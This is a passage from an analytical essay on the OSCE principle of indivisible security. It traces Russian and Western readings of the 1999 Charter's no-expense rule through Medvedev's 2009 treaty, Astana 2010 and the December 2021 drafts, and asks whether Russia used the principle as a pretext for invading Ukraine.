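The no-expense rule follows, with no "however" or "provided that", and commits States not to strengthen their own security "at the expense of the security of other ...". The leaders did not say what counts as an expense, who measures it, or whether the rule limits the right to join alliances, which they had affirmed three sentences earlier.

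The last sentence denies any state, group or organisation a "pre-eminent responsibility" for peace in the region, or a sphere of influence there. Both sides had asked for something like this. Kühn quotes a Russian proposal of 1995 that no state, group or organisation should claim a "dominant responsibility" or set up spheres of influence, and Ghebali finds much the same idea in the EU's paper of March 1999. Ghebali thinks Russia could certainly read the wording as aimed at NATO. But it also condemned by implication Russia's idea of a "near abroad", the former Soviet republics where Moscow claimed special interests. This is an unusually clear case of constructive ambiguity, since rivals asked for nearly the same sentence so that each could use it against the other.

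Nothing elsewhere in the Charter settles which clause prevails. Paragraph 9 repeats the interdependence claim, and paragraph 10 keeps consensus as the basis for decisions. Under paragraph 7, all commitments "apply equally to each participating State", but this treats the states equally without ranking the commitments. The omission was probably deliberate. Moscow would have found it very hard to sign a text that put the freedom to join alliances first, and every country that hoped to join NATO would have rejected one that put the no-expense rule first.

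### A neighbour applies to join NATO

Suppose that a country bordering Russia applies to join NATO. Both governments have signed the Charter and both rely on paragraph 8.

| Sentence | As Moscow would apply it | As the applicant would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal right to security | Membership would give the applicant a guarantee that Russia lacks | Russia has nuclear weapons and allies of its own, and the applicant has neither |
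| Freedom to choose alliances | The applicant may choose, but only within the no-expense rule | The right is inherent and needs nobody's permission |
| Right to neutrality | Neutrality is available and would threaten nobody | Neutrality is a right, and nobody can turn it into a duty |
| Respect for others' rights | The applicant must respect Russia's equal right to security | Russia has promised to respect exactly this choice |
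| No-expense rule | NATO forces could move up to the border and shorten Russia's warning of an attack | NATO is a defensive alliance, and a Russian veto would buy Russia a buffer at the applicant's expense |
| No leading role or sphere of influence | NATO is making itself the body that decides Europe's security | A right to forbid a neighbour's alliances is a sphere of influence |

On the question of membership alone, the applicant has the better argument. The freedom-of-alliance clause specifically covers alliances, while the no-expense rule is general, and lawyers usually let a specific provision govern the case it was written for. Paragraph 8 is not law, but the same reasoning applies. Lawyers also try to read a text so that no part of it becomes pointless. If a neighbour's objection were enough to make joining an alliance a breach, the freedom to choose alliances would mean nothing in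 the only cases where anyone disputes it. If joining is always allowed, the no-expense rule can still apply to what the allies do afterwards.

Moscow's argument is stronger on deployments. A missile battery or an armoured division near the border can reduce Russia's security whatever its owners intend, and the freedom-of-alliance clause does not entitle an alliance to put them in any particular place. The fairest reading of paragraph 8 may be that a state is free to join an alliance, and that its allies should show restraint in what they station on its territory. This was roughly the bargain of the Founding Act. Moscow can answer that membership and deployments cannot be separated, since an alliance that admits a country must prepare to defend it.

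No one has the authority to settle the matter. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia could block a ruling for the applicant, and the applicant could block a ruling for Russia. Each would keep its own interpretation and have a signed text to support it.

### Medvedev's draft treaty

Russia next tried to turn the no-expense rule into law. In April 2008 NATO promised Ukraine and Georgia that they would eventually become members. In June, less than a month after taking office, President Dmitry Medvedev called in Berlin for a legally binding treaty on European security. Russia and Georgia fought a war in August, after which Moscow recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states. In October, at Evian in France, Medvedev listed what the treaty should forbid. The first item was ensuring one's own security at the expense of others, and another was the growth of alliances in ways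 that threatened other parties.

The Kremlin published a draft European security treaty on 29 November 2009, two days before the OSCE's foreign ministers met in Athens. The full text, which appears in Bruxelles2's *Projet de traité sur la sécurité européenne* (2009), has fourteen articles. Under Article 1, the parties would cooperate on the principles of "indivisible, equal and undiminished security". Article 2 would forbid them to undertake or support "any actions or activities affecting significantly security of any other Party". Parties that belonged to alliances would also have to try to ensure that the alliances' decisions had no such effect.

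Article 2 is much broader than the no-expense rule. Under the 1999 wording, a state breaks the rule only if it strengthens its own security at the expense of another state's. Article 2 drops the first condition, so a state could be in breach without gaining anything. Read literally, it would prohibit even actions that *improved* another party's security, because the drafters left out the word "adversely". The draft preserves the right to neutrality and refers to the 1999 Charter, but it does not repeat the right to join an alliance. Kühn writes that such contradictions must be either deliberate or "the result of almost unbelievably sloppy work".

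The draft's procedure for disputes had several stages:

1. A party could ask another for information about any significant legislative, administrative or organisational measure that, "in the opinion of the Requesting Party", might affect its security.
2. A party that saw a violation, or the threat of one, could request consultations, and any other party could join them.
3. A participant could then propose a conference, which would need the support of two parties and the attendance of two-thirds of them. It would decide by consensus, and its decisions would be binding.
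4. After an armed attack or the threat of one, an extraordinary conference could meet with four-fifths of the parties present. It would decide unanimously, without the vote of a party responsible for the attack.

If the treaty had been in force when a neighbour of Russia applied to NATO, Russia could have demanded information, then consultations, then a conference. The conference would have decided by consensus, so it could not have ordered a state to stop something unless that state agreed. Kühn nevertheless thinks that Russia could have blocked the accession as inconsistent with the treaty's principles, although he says a little later that the conference would be no more than a place to talk. De Haas goes further in *Medvedev's Alternative European Security Architecture*, arguing that the conference's binding decisions would make independent Western action on security virtually impossible,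 but the consensus rule does not support this.

Moscow would also have gained from the ban in Article 2, which would have bound the parties in law even if no conference ever agreed that someone had broken it. Russia could have declared each new accession illegal, and the more cautious NATO governments would have had to ask their lawyers whether Russia was right. A government that ignores the no-expense rule today faces a political complaint, but under the draft it would have been accused of breaking a treaty, with no court that could clear it.

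The same tactic would have worked against Russia. Kühn gives the example of Moldova, which could have called the Russian troops on its territory a violation. Russia would then have vetoed any decision against itself. The rule for armed attacks has a similar flaw, because the parties would have to agree on who attacked before they knew whose vote to exclude. In the Georgian war they disagreed about who had attacked.

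### Why NATO saw no need for it

NATO's secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, politely turned the proposal down when he visited Moscow in December 2009. He said no new treaty was necessary "because we do have a framework already", according to The Moscow Times' *NATO Chief Says Medvedev's Pact Unneeded*. The framework consisted of the Founding Act, a 2002 declaration that set up a new NATO–Russia Council, and the 1999 Charter. He was willing to discuss Russia's ideas, and according to RFE/RL he told reporters that the OSCE was a suitable forum.

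On the same visit Rasmussen said that Ukraine and Georgia would eventually join NATO. He saw no conflict between this promise and the Charter he cited, because he read the Charter as allowing them to join. His Russian hosts read it as ruling this out, which was why they wanted a new document. By pointing to the existing texts, Rasmussen was relying on the ambiguity that Russia was complaining about.

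The Arms Control Association's *Russia Drafts European Security Pact* reports that the French foreign minister objected that the draft did not mention arms control, human rights or the conflict in Georgia. Georgia's foreign minister saw no reason to redesign Europe's security "in accordance to the whims of one revisionist power".

In *From a "Treaty to Replace All Treaties" to Addressing Europe's Core Security*, Trenin (2009), who directed the Carnegie Moscow Center think tank, called the principle of equal and undivided security commendable and thanked Medvedev for starting the conversation. But he found a "cardinal flaw" in the draft because it leaves open what counts as a legitimate security interest. The disputes in the South Caucasus showed how far apart governments could be on that question. He argued that more procedure would not help states whose disagreements came from different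 interests and histories.

Some critics overstated their case. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian President Medvedev Submits Draft Treaty on European Security Architecture* warned that "four or five" countries could authorise military action under Article 8, but the draft required the agreement of four-fifths of the parties. Since the treaty needed twenty-five ratifications to take effect, at least twenty countries would have had to agree. The Jamestown piece also treated as sinister a clause in which the parties declare that their existing obligations are compatible with the treaty and promise to take on no incompatible ones. NATO's founding treaty has a very similar clause.

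### Lavrov's numbers

On 4 December 2009 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, gave the NATO–Russia Council a shorter draft agreement on the basic principles of security relations among the Council's members, which Weitz (2012) describes as complementary to Medvedev's treaty. *The 2009 Lavrov Treaty* (Nassauer, 2016) quotes the draft's definition of the forces that neither Russia nor the older NATO members could station permanently in the rest of Europe. The definition covered any combat brigade, air wing or helicopter battalion, or more than 41 tanks, 188 armoured combat vehicles, 90 large artillery pieces, 24 combat aircraft or 24 attack helicopters. A deployment of more than 42 days in a year counted as permanent.

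This proposal gave the 1997 pledge a measurable trigger twelve years after it was made, but NATO rejected it as well. The Egmont Institute (2013), a Belgian research institute, observed that the limits were very low. The emergency provision was worse, because states facing a threat could exceed the limits only "with the consent of all the Parties", including Russia. A Baltic government that feared a Russian attack would have needed Russia's permission to bring in a large allied force for more than six weeks.

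NATO did not even want to negotiate the numbers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian President Medvedev Submits Draft Security Architecture Treaty* argues that negotiating with Moscow over how many allied troops Poland or Estonia might host would have made those countries second-class members. Nassauer, drawing partly on leaked American diplomatic cables, adds other reasons. The alliance was discussing whether to extend its plans for defending Poland to the Baltic states, and some allies suspected that Lavrov's draft was meant to block the extension. Others did not want to give up their leverage over Russia on conventional arms control, or feared that Moscow would exploit differences among the allies.

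### The defenders' case

The Russian diplomat Vladimir Voronkov gave the fullest defence of Medvedev's proposal in *The OSCE Summit and the European Security Treaty*. He starts from the imbalance between the legal guarantees inside NATO and the political promises that everyone else receives, which Lavrov was still complaining about in 2017. Voronkov argues that this imbalance makes NATO members feel privileged and unwilling to listen, and leads every other country to believe that the only real security lies in joining them. In his view, a treaty would put all states on the same footing without threatening NATO, which could itself become a party.

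Voronkov offers two wars as evidence. In 1999 NATO attacked Yugoslavia, an OSCE state, without the approval of the UN or the OSCE. In 2008 NATO governments took Georgia's side and would not hear Russia's explanation, even though an independent inquiry later confirmed that Georgian forces had attacked the town of Tskhinvali. (The inquiry also found that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence, which he leaves out.)

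The wars are weak evidence for a new treaty, because the UN Charter already bans the use of force and is as binding as a treaty can be. The Charter did not restrain NATO in 1999 or Russia in 2008, and it is hard to see why another ban, enforced by a conference that any party could block, would have done better. Kühn is sure that the draft's procedures would not have stopped the Georgian war from escalating. The treaty would also have left NATO's members better protected than other states. Article 7 would only have entitled each party to help a victim of attack, whereas NATO's members are obliged to help each other. Georgia would have received this weaker guarantee and lost much of its chance at NATO's.

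The case for discussing the proposals is stronger than the case for signing them. Kühn, who is scathing about the text, lists the grievances that led to it. They include verbal assurances to Moscow in 1990 that NATO would not move its forces east, the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty in 2002, and the recognition of Kosovo as an independent state. He feared that a passive West would miss the chance for dialogue, and his fear proved largely justified. Medvedev had written to the leaders of the other 55 OSCE states, and by August 2010 only 21 had replied. Voronkov complains that, unlike Russia's allies, Western governments showed no desire to work on the text.

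Nassauer defends one element in particular, Lavrov's proposal for a legal duty to consult in a crisis. NATO had suspended the NATO–Russia Council after the Georgian war, and in 2014 it halted practical cooperation with Russia and cut back the dialogue, just when both sides most needed to talk. The Founding Act already contained a political promise to consult promptly, which evidently was not strong enough. A binding duty to meet would have demanded little of NATO and would not have required agreement on whose security was at whose expense. The alliance could have offered to adopt it without the troop limits. Russia might have refused, but NATO would have learned its position with little effort.

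### Astana, 2010

Debate moved to the OSCE, where Greece and then Kazakhstan ran a series of talks on European security known as the Corfu Process. Kazakhstan wanted an OSCE summit, the first in eleven years, and hosted it in Astana on 1 and 2 December 2010. Leaders of 56 states met to adopt a declaration of principles and a plan of action, but adopted only the declaration, in a session that resumed after midnight. The declaration and the closing statements are in the OSCE's *Second Day of the Astana Summit Meeting* (2010).

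Paragraph 3 of the declaration repeats all six sentences of the Charter's paragraph 8, nearly word for word and in the same order. It includes the freedom-of-alliance clause and the no-expense rule, again with nothing linking them. The leaders moved the interdependence claim to the front of the paragraph and added a promise to keep only the military forces they needed for their "legitimate individual or collective security needs", taking into account "the legitimate security concerns of other States". The word "collective" suits members of an alliance, and "concerns of other States" suits states that worry about one. Both phrases depend on the meaning of "legitimate", which Trenin had said the Medvedev draft left open.

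The plan of action failed over the unresolved conflicts in Georgia, Moldova and Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan disputed. The United States said that it could not accept a plan that did not deal with them adequately. Russia blamed the "ideology-driven approach" of some other delegations. Moldova again asked Russia to withdraw its troops, who should have left eight years earlier under the commitment welcomed at Istanbul. Specifying a place and a date did not make Russia leave, but it let Moldova explain the breach simply, without a theory of indivisible security.

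Kemp (2025) credits Kazakhstan with the OSCE's first high-level consensus document in eight years, but asks whether the Astana summit was a success for the organisation itself. The Czech delegation was harsher, saying that the opportunity to agree on a plan was lost and "so was the relevance of the OSCE".

OSCE rules allow a government to attach its interpretation of a document to the text. At Astana the EU, Canada, Moldova, Romania and the Czech Republic attached such statements, which covered Georgia, Moldova, human rights, arms control and the missing plan. None of these parties explained how it thought the freedom to join alliances related to the no-expense rule, and neither did Russia or the United States in their closing remarks. The Kazakh chair came closest to giving guidance by recalling the Helsinki formula that each principle must be interpreted "taking into account the others".

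## Russia's draft treaties of December 2021 and the replies

On 15 December 2021, while Russia was massing troops around Ukraine, its officials gave the visiting American diplomat Karen Donfried two draft agreements, a treaty with the United States and an agreement with the members of NATO. The foreign ministry published them two days later. Weitz (2021) reports in *Moscow's Cold War Nostalgia* that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, insisted they were one package and that the West could not pick out the parts it liked.

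Governments rarely open a negotiation with draft treaties, as Russia did in December 2021. A draft normally comes after diplomats have been talking for some time and need a text to argue over. Lewis (2021), in *Russian treaty proposals hark back to post-Cold War era*, adds that governments find it hard to give up wording they have proposed. The Russian analyst Lukyanov (2021), in *The West Is Unlikely to Accept Russia's NATO Demands*, thought the two texts resembled ultimatums more than treaties.

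### From the principle to the demands

Both drafts start from the principle of indivisible security. In Article 1 of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty between The United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021), the two countries agree to cooperate on the basis of "indivisible, equal and undiminished security", a phrase from Medvedev's draft of 2009. To that end, neither country may undertake or support activities "that affect the security of the other Party", or adopt security measures, alone or in an alliance, that "could undermine core security interests of the other Party".

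The first duty is even broader than the one in Medvedev's draft, which covered only actions that affected another party's security "significantly". The 2021 text drops that word and, read literally, would cover almost any change to either country's armed forces. The second duty applies to any measure that "could" undermine a core interest, even if no harm occurs, and each government would decide for itself which of its interests were "core".

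Article 1 of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Agreement on measures to ensure the security of The Russian Federation* (2021), the NATO draft, repeats almost word for word the rule in the OSCE's 1999 Charter that states will not strengthen their security at the expense of other states' security. This would have turned a politically binding commitment into a treaty obligation. The drafters cited the Charter in the preambles of both drafts but left out its clause on the freedom to choose alliances. They also added a duty not to create situations that "pose or could be perceived as a threat" to another party.

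Medvedev had proposed a general rule and a series of conferences to argue about its application. The 2021 drafts provide only for consultations, not conferences, because Moscow had already decided how the rule applied and wrote its conclusions into the later articles. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, Lavrov told Putin in February 2022 that the initiatives aimed to ensure the indivisibility of security, including by stopping NATO's expansion, keeping strike weapons away and returning to the military configuration of 1997.

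The draft treaty with the United States would have required Washington to "deny accession" to every former Soviet republic, and the draft agreement with NATO would have required its members to give up any further enlargement. NATO admits members unanimously, so the United States could have kept these countries out with its veto. Brookings (2021), an American think tank, objected that Washington could never persuade its 29 allies to abandon the open-door policy, under which any suitable European country may apply, but the Russian plan did not depend on persuading them. The NATO draft did not need every ally's agreement either. It would have entered into force once more than half of the signatories ratified it, or sixteen if Russia and all thirty allies had signed. If Poland had refused to ratify, those that had ratified would still have been bound to keep Ukraine out.

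Article 4 of the NATO draft would have barred Russia and the countries that belonged to NATO on 27 May 1997, the day NATO and Russia signed the Founding Act, from keeping more forces in any other European state than they had there on that date. Weitz lists fourteen countries that joined the alliance later, from Estonia to Albania. Some coverage overstated the demand. Euromaidan Press' *Media leak classified response of NATO & US*, for example, reported that Russia wanted NATO to expel these fourteen countries, when the draft would only have required their allies to withdraw troops.

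That still went well beyond the pledge in the Founding Act and Lavrov's 2009 limit of just under a brigade. The 2021 draft set the limit at the forces present in May 1997, before any of the fourteen had joined NATO, so for most of them it would have been close to zero. Brookings notes that NATO deployed virtually no troops in these countries until 2014. The clause would therefore mainly have removed the forces NATO sent after Russia seized Crimea. In an emergency, the allies could have sent more only "with the consent of all the Parties", a condition Russia had also put in its 2009 proposal.

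Article 4 of the NATO draft would have bound Russia too, limiting its troops in Belarus and Moldova to the 1997 level, so Brookings is not quite right that the draft would not have required Russia to redeploy any forces. But most of the troops that alarmed Ukraine were on Russian soil, where the limit would not have applied. Russia regarded Crimea as its own territory and denied having soldiers anywhere else in Ukraine.

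Other clauses would have bound only one side. The United States would have been barred from setting up bases in former Soviet republics outside NATO or developing military cooperation with them. NATO's members would have been barred from conducting "any military activity" in Ukraine or in other states of Eastern Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. The drafts did not define Eastern Europe, so a strict reader might have included Poland, which had belonged to NATO since 1999. Russia accepted no matching limit on its own activity in these countries. Ukraine would not have been a party to either agreement, although both would have restricted which alliances it could join.

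### Sorting the clauses by trigger

Some of these clauses are triggered by what a party perceives, and others by something measurable. The table sorts the main clauses by type of trigger, with the two texts labelled the US draft and the NATO draft.

| Clause | Article | Trigger | Who could establish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activities that "affect the security" of the other party | US draft, 1 | Perception | The government that feels affected |
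| No situations that "could be perceived as a threat" | NATO draft, 1 | Perception | The government that feels threatened |
| No forces abroad where the other party could see them as a threat | US draft, 5 | Perception | The government that feels threatened |
| No heavy bombers or warships in places from which they can strike | US draft, 5 | Partly measurable | Anyone who knows the range of the weapons on board |
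| No more foreign troops than in May 1997 | NATO draft, 4 | Measurable | Inspectors, if the parties first agreed on the 1997 figures |
| No exercises above brigade level near the border | NATO draft, 7 | Measurable | Observers, once the parties agreed on the width of the zone |
| No ground-launched missiles of intermediate or shorter range within reach | US draft, 6; NATO draft, 5 | Measurable | Inspectors at missile bases |
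| No nuclear weapons outside national territory | US draft, 7 | Measurable | Inspectors at storage sites |
| No new NATO members | US draft, 4; NATO draft, 6 | Measurable | Anyone who follows the news |

The clause on forces abroad in the US draft exempts deployments "within the national territories of the Parties". Russia borders Ukraine and several NATO members, while the United States is an ocean away. An American brigade in Romania could therefore have been a breach whenever Russia felt threatened, but a Russian army on its own side of the Ukrainian border never could. The NATO draft lacks this exception, either because the drafters forgot it or because they did not think they needed it. Estonia could therefore have validly complained under Article 1 that a Russian exercise just across the border looked threatening.

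Weitz thought the clauses on threats could cover any action a government found objectionable. He also pointed out that the two sides would disagree about NATO enlargement, the most important case. Russian analysts would see it as a danger to Russia, and NATO officials would answer that it made Russia safer by making its neighbours more secure. He asked how anyone would measure "equal security".

The measurable clauses avoid that problem, though several are lopsided in other ways. The missile clause in the US draft covers only weapons that can reach the other party's territory. As Brookings noted, it would have kept American missiles out of Europe but left Russia free to aim its own at Germany. The equivalent clause in the NATO draft protects every party, and Brookings thought it worth considering further if Russia agreed that it covered the 9M729, a cruise missile whose deployment, according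 to the United States, broke the 1987 treaty banning such weapons. The clause on bombers has a similar flaw, because some Russian bombers can reportedly hit North America without leaving Russian airspace.

Only the United States had nuclear weapons in other countries in 2021, so Russia's draft article would have required only the United States to withdraw any. Two years later, Russia announced that it was moving some of its nuclear weapons to Belarus, which would clearly have breached the article.

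The ban on new members would have been as easy to check as any other clause, but it was among the least acceptable to NATO. A measurable trigger lets governments check whether everyone is complying with an agreement, but it doesn't give them a reason to want it.

### The replies of 26 January

On 8 January 2022, before any talks began, a senior US official said that both sides would have to make essentially the same commitments and that the United States had no intention of putting offensive missiles in Ukraine, according to the White House's *Background press call by a senior administration official on Russia* (2022). The NATO–Russia Council met on 12 January. On 26 January the United States and NATO delivered separate written replies, which the Spanish newspaper El País published a week later. PISM's *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* (2022) reports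 that a Pentagon spokesman confirmed the American text was authentic.

The US and NATO replies both rejected Russia's main demands. NATO would remain open to new members and keep its troops in the east, and the allies told Russia to withdraw its own forces from Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova. According to The Moscow Times (2022), summarising El País, the main difference between the replies was Washington's offer to discuss indivisible security "and our respective interpretations of that concept". Washington's own interpretation, as quoted by Graef and Kühn, was that indivisibility was "one concept in the rich context of the many commitments" that OSCE states had made, and "cannot be viewed in isolation".

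The American reply also cited the principle selectively. Civil.ge's *Leak* quotes a passage from the original English that cites the 2010 Astana declaration for "equal and indivisible security" and for the right to choose alliances. The passage omits the rule, in the same paragraph of the declaration, that states will not strengthen their security at the expense of other states' security.

The practical offers were more substantial. The United States proposed that both countries promise not to place offensive ground-launched missiles or permanent combat forces in Ukraine. PISM points out that, despite its equal wording, this promise would have required more of Russia, which would have had to leave Crimea and the Donbas, while American troops were in Ukraine only for limited training. Washington also offered broader talks on intermediate-range missiles, earlier notice of large exercises, and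 steps to reduce the risks from nuclear bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022) compares the proposals and finds nothing in the Russian drafts to match the American proposal for talks on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

The most concrete offer concerned missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. Russia had long suspected that the Aegis Ashore launchers there could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at its territory. The United States was willing to work out a way for Russia to confirm that neither site held Tomahawks, which inspectors could establish. In return it wanted the same openness at two Russian missile bases "of our choosing", according to AP's *Leaked text suggests possible US-Russia missile arrangement*. Romania and Poland would have had to consent, and Washington would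 make progress on any of these topics only if Russia stepped back from its threatening actions towards Ukraine.

MEMRI's *Confidential NATO, U.S. Responses To Russian Demand For Security Guarantees* (2022) gives both replies at length, but in English translated back from Russian, so anyone quoting them needs to know which English version they have. The translation twice renders the NATO–Russia Council (NRC) as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US agency that licenses nuclear power stations.

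Other changes are harder to spot. In the original, the Americans affirm "comprehensive, cooperative, equal and indivisible security", but the MEMRI version changes "cooperative" to "collective", which suggests a promise to act together against an aggressor. It also changes NATO's old pledge about "substantial combat forces" to one about "significant combat units". Governments had been arguing over the exact words of that pledge since 1997, so even a careful translator can change what seems to be at stake.

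### Thirty-seven letters

On 27 January Lavrov conceded that the replies contained some rational points on secondary matters, according to OSW's *The US and NATO respond to the Kremlin's demands* (2022), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre. He praised the American text as "a model of diplomatic decency" but was scathing about NATO's. The next day he wrote to the foreign ministers of 37 countries in Europe and North America. A German journal printed the English text as *Die westlichen Länder nehmen sich nur die für sie passenden Elemente heraus* (Lawrow, 2022), using the German spelling of his name.

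Lavrov asked each minister how their government understood the duty not to strengthen its own security at the expense of others, and how it intended to fulfil that duty "in practical terms in the current circumstances". He also asked any government that no longer accepted the duty to say so openly. The question was reasonable, and nobody had properly answered it since 1999.

Lavrov's own account of paragraph 8 was less careful. He wrote that it "directly conditions" the freedom to choose alliances on the no-expense rule, but no words in the paragraph make one depend on the other. He discussed five of its six sentences and skipped the fourth, which Ukraine would have quoted, in which states promise to respect one another's rights "in these regards". He also made much of the phrase "as they evolve", which follows the words about treaties of alliance. He took it to mean that alliances had to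 give up deterrence and merge into an all-European system, but the phrase is much too short to support that reading.

He also complained that Western representatives avoided mentioning the 1999 Charter and the Astana declaration. That may have been true of their speeches, but in their written replies two days earlier, NATO had cited the Charter and the United States had cited Astana. It was fair, though, to complain that they quoted only the half about alliances.

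His best evidence was another OSCE document, the 1994 Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security. Under the Code, states are free to choose their alliances "bearing in mind the legitimate security concerns of other States", which does tie that freedom to their neighbours' concerns. But a government can bear a concern in mind and still decide against it, so the Code supports a duty to consider Russia's concerns more than it supports a Russian veto.

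The 37 governments replied through two letters sent on 10 February, one from the European Union on behalf of its 27 members and one from NATO. In EEAS's *Russia* (2022), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, EU foreign policy chief Josep Borrell said that only those who wanted to divide the members would question the decision to reply together. Interfax's *Russia cannot accept West's 'collective' reply to challenge on indivisible security* quotes Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, as objecting that governments had taken on OSCE commitments "in a national capacity" and had to answer for them in the same way. On 14 February, Lavrov told Putin that he had received "two small pieces of paper", both unsatisfactory, according to Interfax's *Lavrov describes replies to Russia's request regarding indivisible security interpretation as unsatisfactory* (2022).

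Zakharova was right that states had signed the OSCE texts individually, but nothing in those texts stops them from agreeing on a common answer. Demanding separate replies also fits poorly with the principle of indivisible security.

The Western governments also missed an opportunity. According to Zakharova, their letters invited Russia to a dialogue but did not answer its question. The governments could have given a short, defensible answer by citing the 1997 bargain, which combined freedom to join NATO with restraint in deployments. PISM had made much the same point about NATO's restraint a week earlier. Such an answer would hardly have stopped an invasion, but it would have put a Western reading of the no-expense rule on record, which none of the earlier summits had done.

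### One package

Russia sent its full response to the Americans on 17 February. In its *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the freedom to choose alliances "is not absolute" and was only half of the formula agreed in 1999. It also cited the principle of indivisible security in the preamble of New START. The ministry denied that Russia was planning an invasion, but threatened "military-technical measures" if Russia did not receive legal guarantees.

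Moscow also rejected the idea that anyone might reasonably worry about its troops, writing that the deployment of Russian forces on Russian territory "does not infringe and cannot infringe" on fundamental American interests. Yet both drafts had rules based on what a government could perceive as a threat. Moscow was claiming the right to feel threatened while denying it to others, and a rule based on perception gives nobody a way to object to that.

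But the two governments had moved closer on several practical matters. Russia was open to discussing limits on ground-launched missiles. It thought agreement was possible on bomber flights and that the proposed site checks in Romania, Poland and Russia could be considered in the future. It was much less receptive to new rules on exercises, which it suspected were a way to "X-ray" its armed forces.

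None of this led to an agreement, because Russia treated its proposals as a package and would not settle the smaller items without a halt to NATO enlargement. The talks failed over a principle that nobody could define, and the few clauses that inspectors could have checked were lost with it. AI negotiators could face the same problem if one government refused to agree on, say, reporting serious accidents until the others accepted its view of what shared safety requires.

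On 21 February 2022 Putin recognised two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine as independent states. In his speech that day, *Address by the President of the Russian Federation* (Putin, 2022), he accepted that every country may choose its alliances, and said there would be no problem "if it were not for one 'but'". He meant the no-expense rule, under which states must not strengthen their own security at the expense of others, and he cited the Istanbul and Astana documents for it. On 24 February he announced the invasion of Ukraine, saying near the start of his speech that Russia had tried for thirty years to agree with NATO on "equal and indivisible security".

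In March 2022, the Russian Federation (2022) told the International Court of Justice that the legal basis for its operation in Ukraine was Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, and customary law. Indivisible security appears only in the speech attached to this submission, not in the legal argument itself. Since the OSCE commitments bind states only politically, even a proven breach by NATO would not have entitled Russia to use force.

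### Was it a pretext?

Several analysts concluded before the invasion that Russia was using the principle as cover. PISM accused Moscow of reading OSCE documents very selectively. It thought Lavrov's letter was meant to divide the allies and shift the blame to NATO, and predicted on 3 February that Russia would find any answer unsatisfactory. Six weeks earlier, Menkiszak (2021) had argued in *Russia's blackmail of the West* that the drafts were too extreme and too public for Moscow to expect agreement. He wrote that a refusal could serve as a propaganda justification for aggression. He listed an attack on Ukraine among Russia's possible next steps, but rated a ground offensive from several directions, which is what happened, as the least likely form of attack. One expert told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that the demands were "a very thin veneer of legitimacy" over a probable invasion.

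In the same VOA report, Michael O'Hanlon, a foreign policy scholar at Brookings, disagreed, saying the drafts contained "the actual, sincere Russian desires", above all to keep NATO out of Russia's neighbourhood. Graef and Kühn, writing ten days before the invasion, made the fullest case that Russia had a grievance. They thought Lavrov had a point, because Europe had not become the common security area that leaders promised in 1990, and Russia had lost its say in decisions that affected it as NATO and the EU grew. In their view, Western governments replied as if nothing had changed in twenty years, listing the documents of 1975, 1990 and 1999 together without mentioning how much they differed on indivisibility.

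Graef and Kühn agreed that Moscow was demanding a veto over NATO enlargement, and wrote that it left out the parts of the Helsinki principles that concern human rights and the use of force. They attributed much of the trouble to Russian weakness. In their view, Russia threatens its neighbours because it cannot attract them, and the threats push them towards NATO. They wanted new negotiations that would begin by reconfirming the ban on the use of force.

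Some of Russia's other complaints were at least partly justified. The Russian Federation (2022) told the OSCE on 13 January that American actions had destroyed most of the treaties underpinning European security, beginning with the treaty limiting missile defence. The United States did withdraw from that treaty, but Russia's own conduct contributed to the end of others.

Russia's selective quotation does not settle whether its complaint was sincere, because the Americans quoted selectively too, and sincere people often do. Lavrov's attempt to separate the allies does not settle it either, because that is ordinary hard bargaining. Russian diplomats had been using the no-expense rule against NATO since the mid-1990s, which counts against the idea that Moscow made up its complaint in 2021.

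The order of events is more damaging to Russia's account. Its troops were already gathering when it presented the drafts, which is consistent with an attempt to extract concessions, an outcome Menkiszak thought the Kremlin would have preferred to war. But Lavrov asked what the rule meant six weeks after Russia had presented drafts containing its own answer, and Russia invaded 27 days after he asked. The OSCE states had taken nearly two years to write the paragraph he was asking about. A week before the invasion, Russia was still describing missiles, bombers and site checks as suitable subjects for talks. If it had mainly feared missiles in Ukraine, it would have had strong reason to find out whether the American offer was serious, but it attacked without doing so.

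On 21 February, Putin answered those who said that Ukraine would not join NATO soon: "If it does not happen tomorrow, then it will happen the day after tomorrow." Informal assurances do have this weakness, because they cannot bind later governments. But that is an argument for a treaty about Ukraine's status, and talks on one might have started from the middle ground of "not now but not never" that Brookings had suggested.

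The rest of that speech weakens the case that Putin's grievance was about security. He said that Ukraine had never had "stable traditions of real statehood" and was now a colony with a puppet regime. Paragraph 8 begins with each state's equal right to security, and he was in effect denying that Ukraine was the kind of state that has that right. A commentary published by the Illiberalism Studies Program, a research programme in Washington, accepted that the concerns in the December drafts might be legitimate but concluded that Putin's two February speeches had "irrevocably strayed" from them.

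Later events support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden followed in 2024. Russia objected but attacked neither. This may be because its army was busy fighting in Ukraine, or because Ukraine matters far more to Moscow than Finland does. But the second explanation implies that the issue was Ukraine itself, more than a rule about alliances that would apply to any neighbour.

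Russia's grievance was probably real, but Moscow also used it as a pretext. Resentment over NATO explains why Russian officials had the phrase "indivisible security" ready and why many Russians found it convincing, but not why the officials dropped the talks in the last week of February.

Russia has kept to its version since. In the peace talks of 2025, Putin and Lavrov demanded that any settlement remove the "root causes" of the war, which they said included NATO's enlargement. At an OSCE meeting on 25 February 2026, the Russian delegation accused Western governments of ignoring eight years of suffering in the Donbas, turning Ukraine into a tool against Russia, and whipping up "hysteria" in early 2022 over routine Russian exercises in Belarus (Russian Federation, 2026). Russian troops who had gone to Belarus for those exercises crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and headed for Kyiv.

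## Shared danger in agreements on nuclear war, the ozone layer and pandemics

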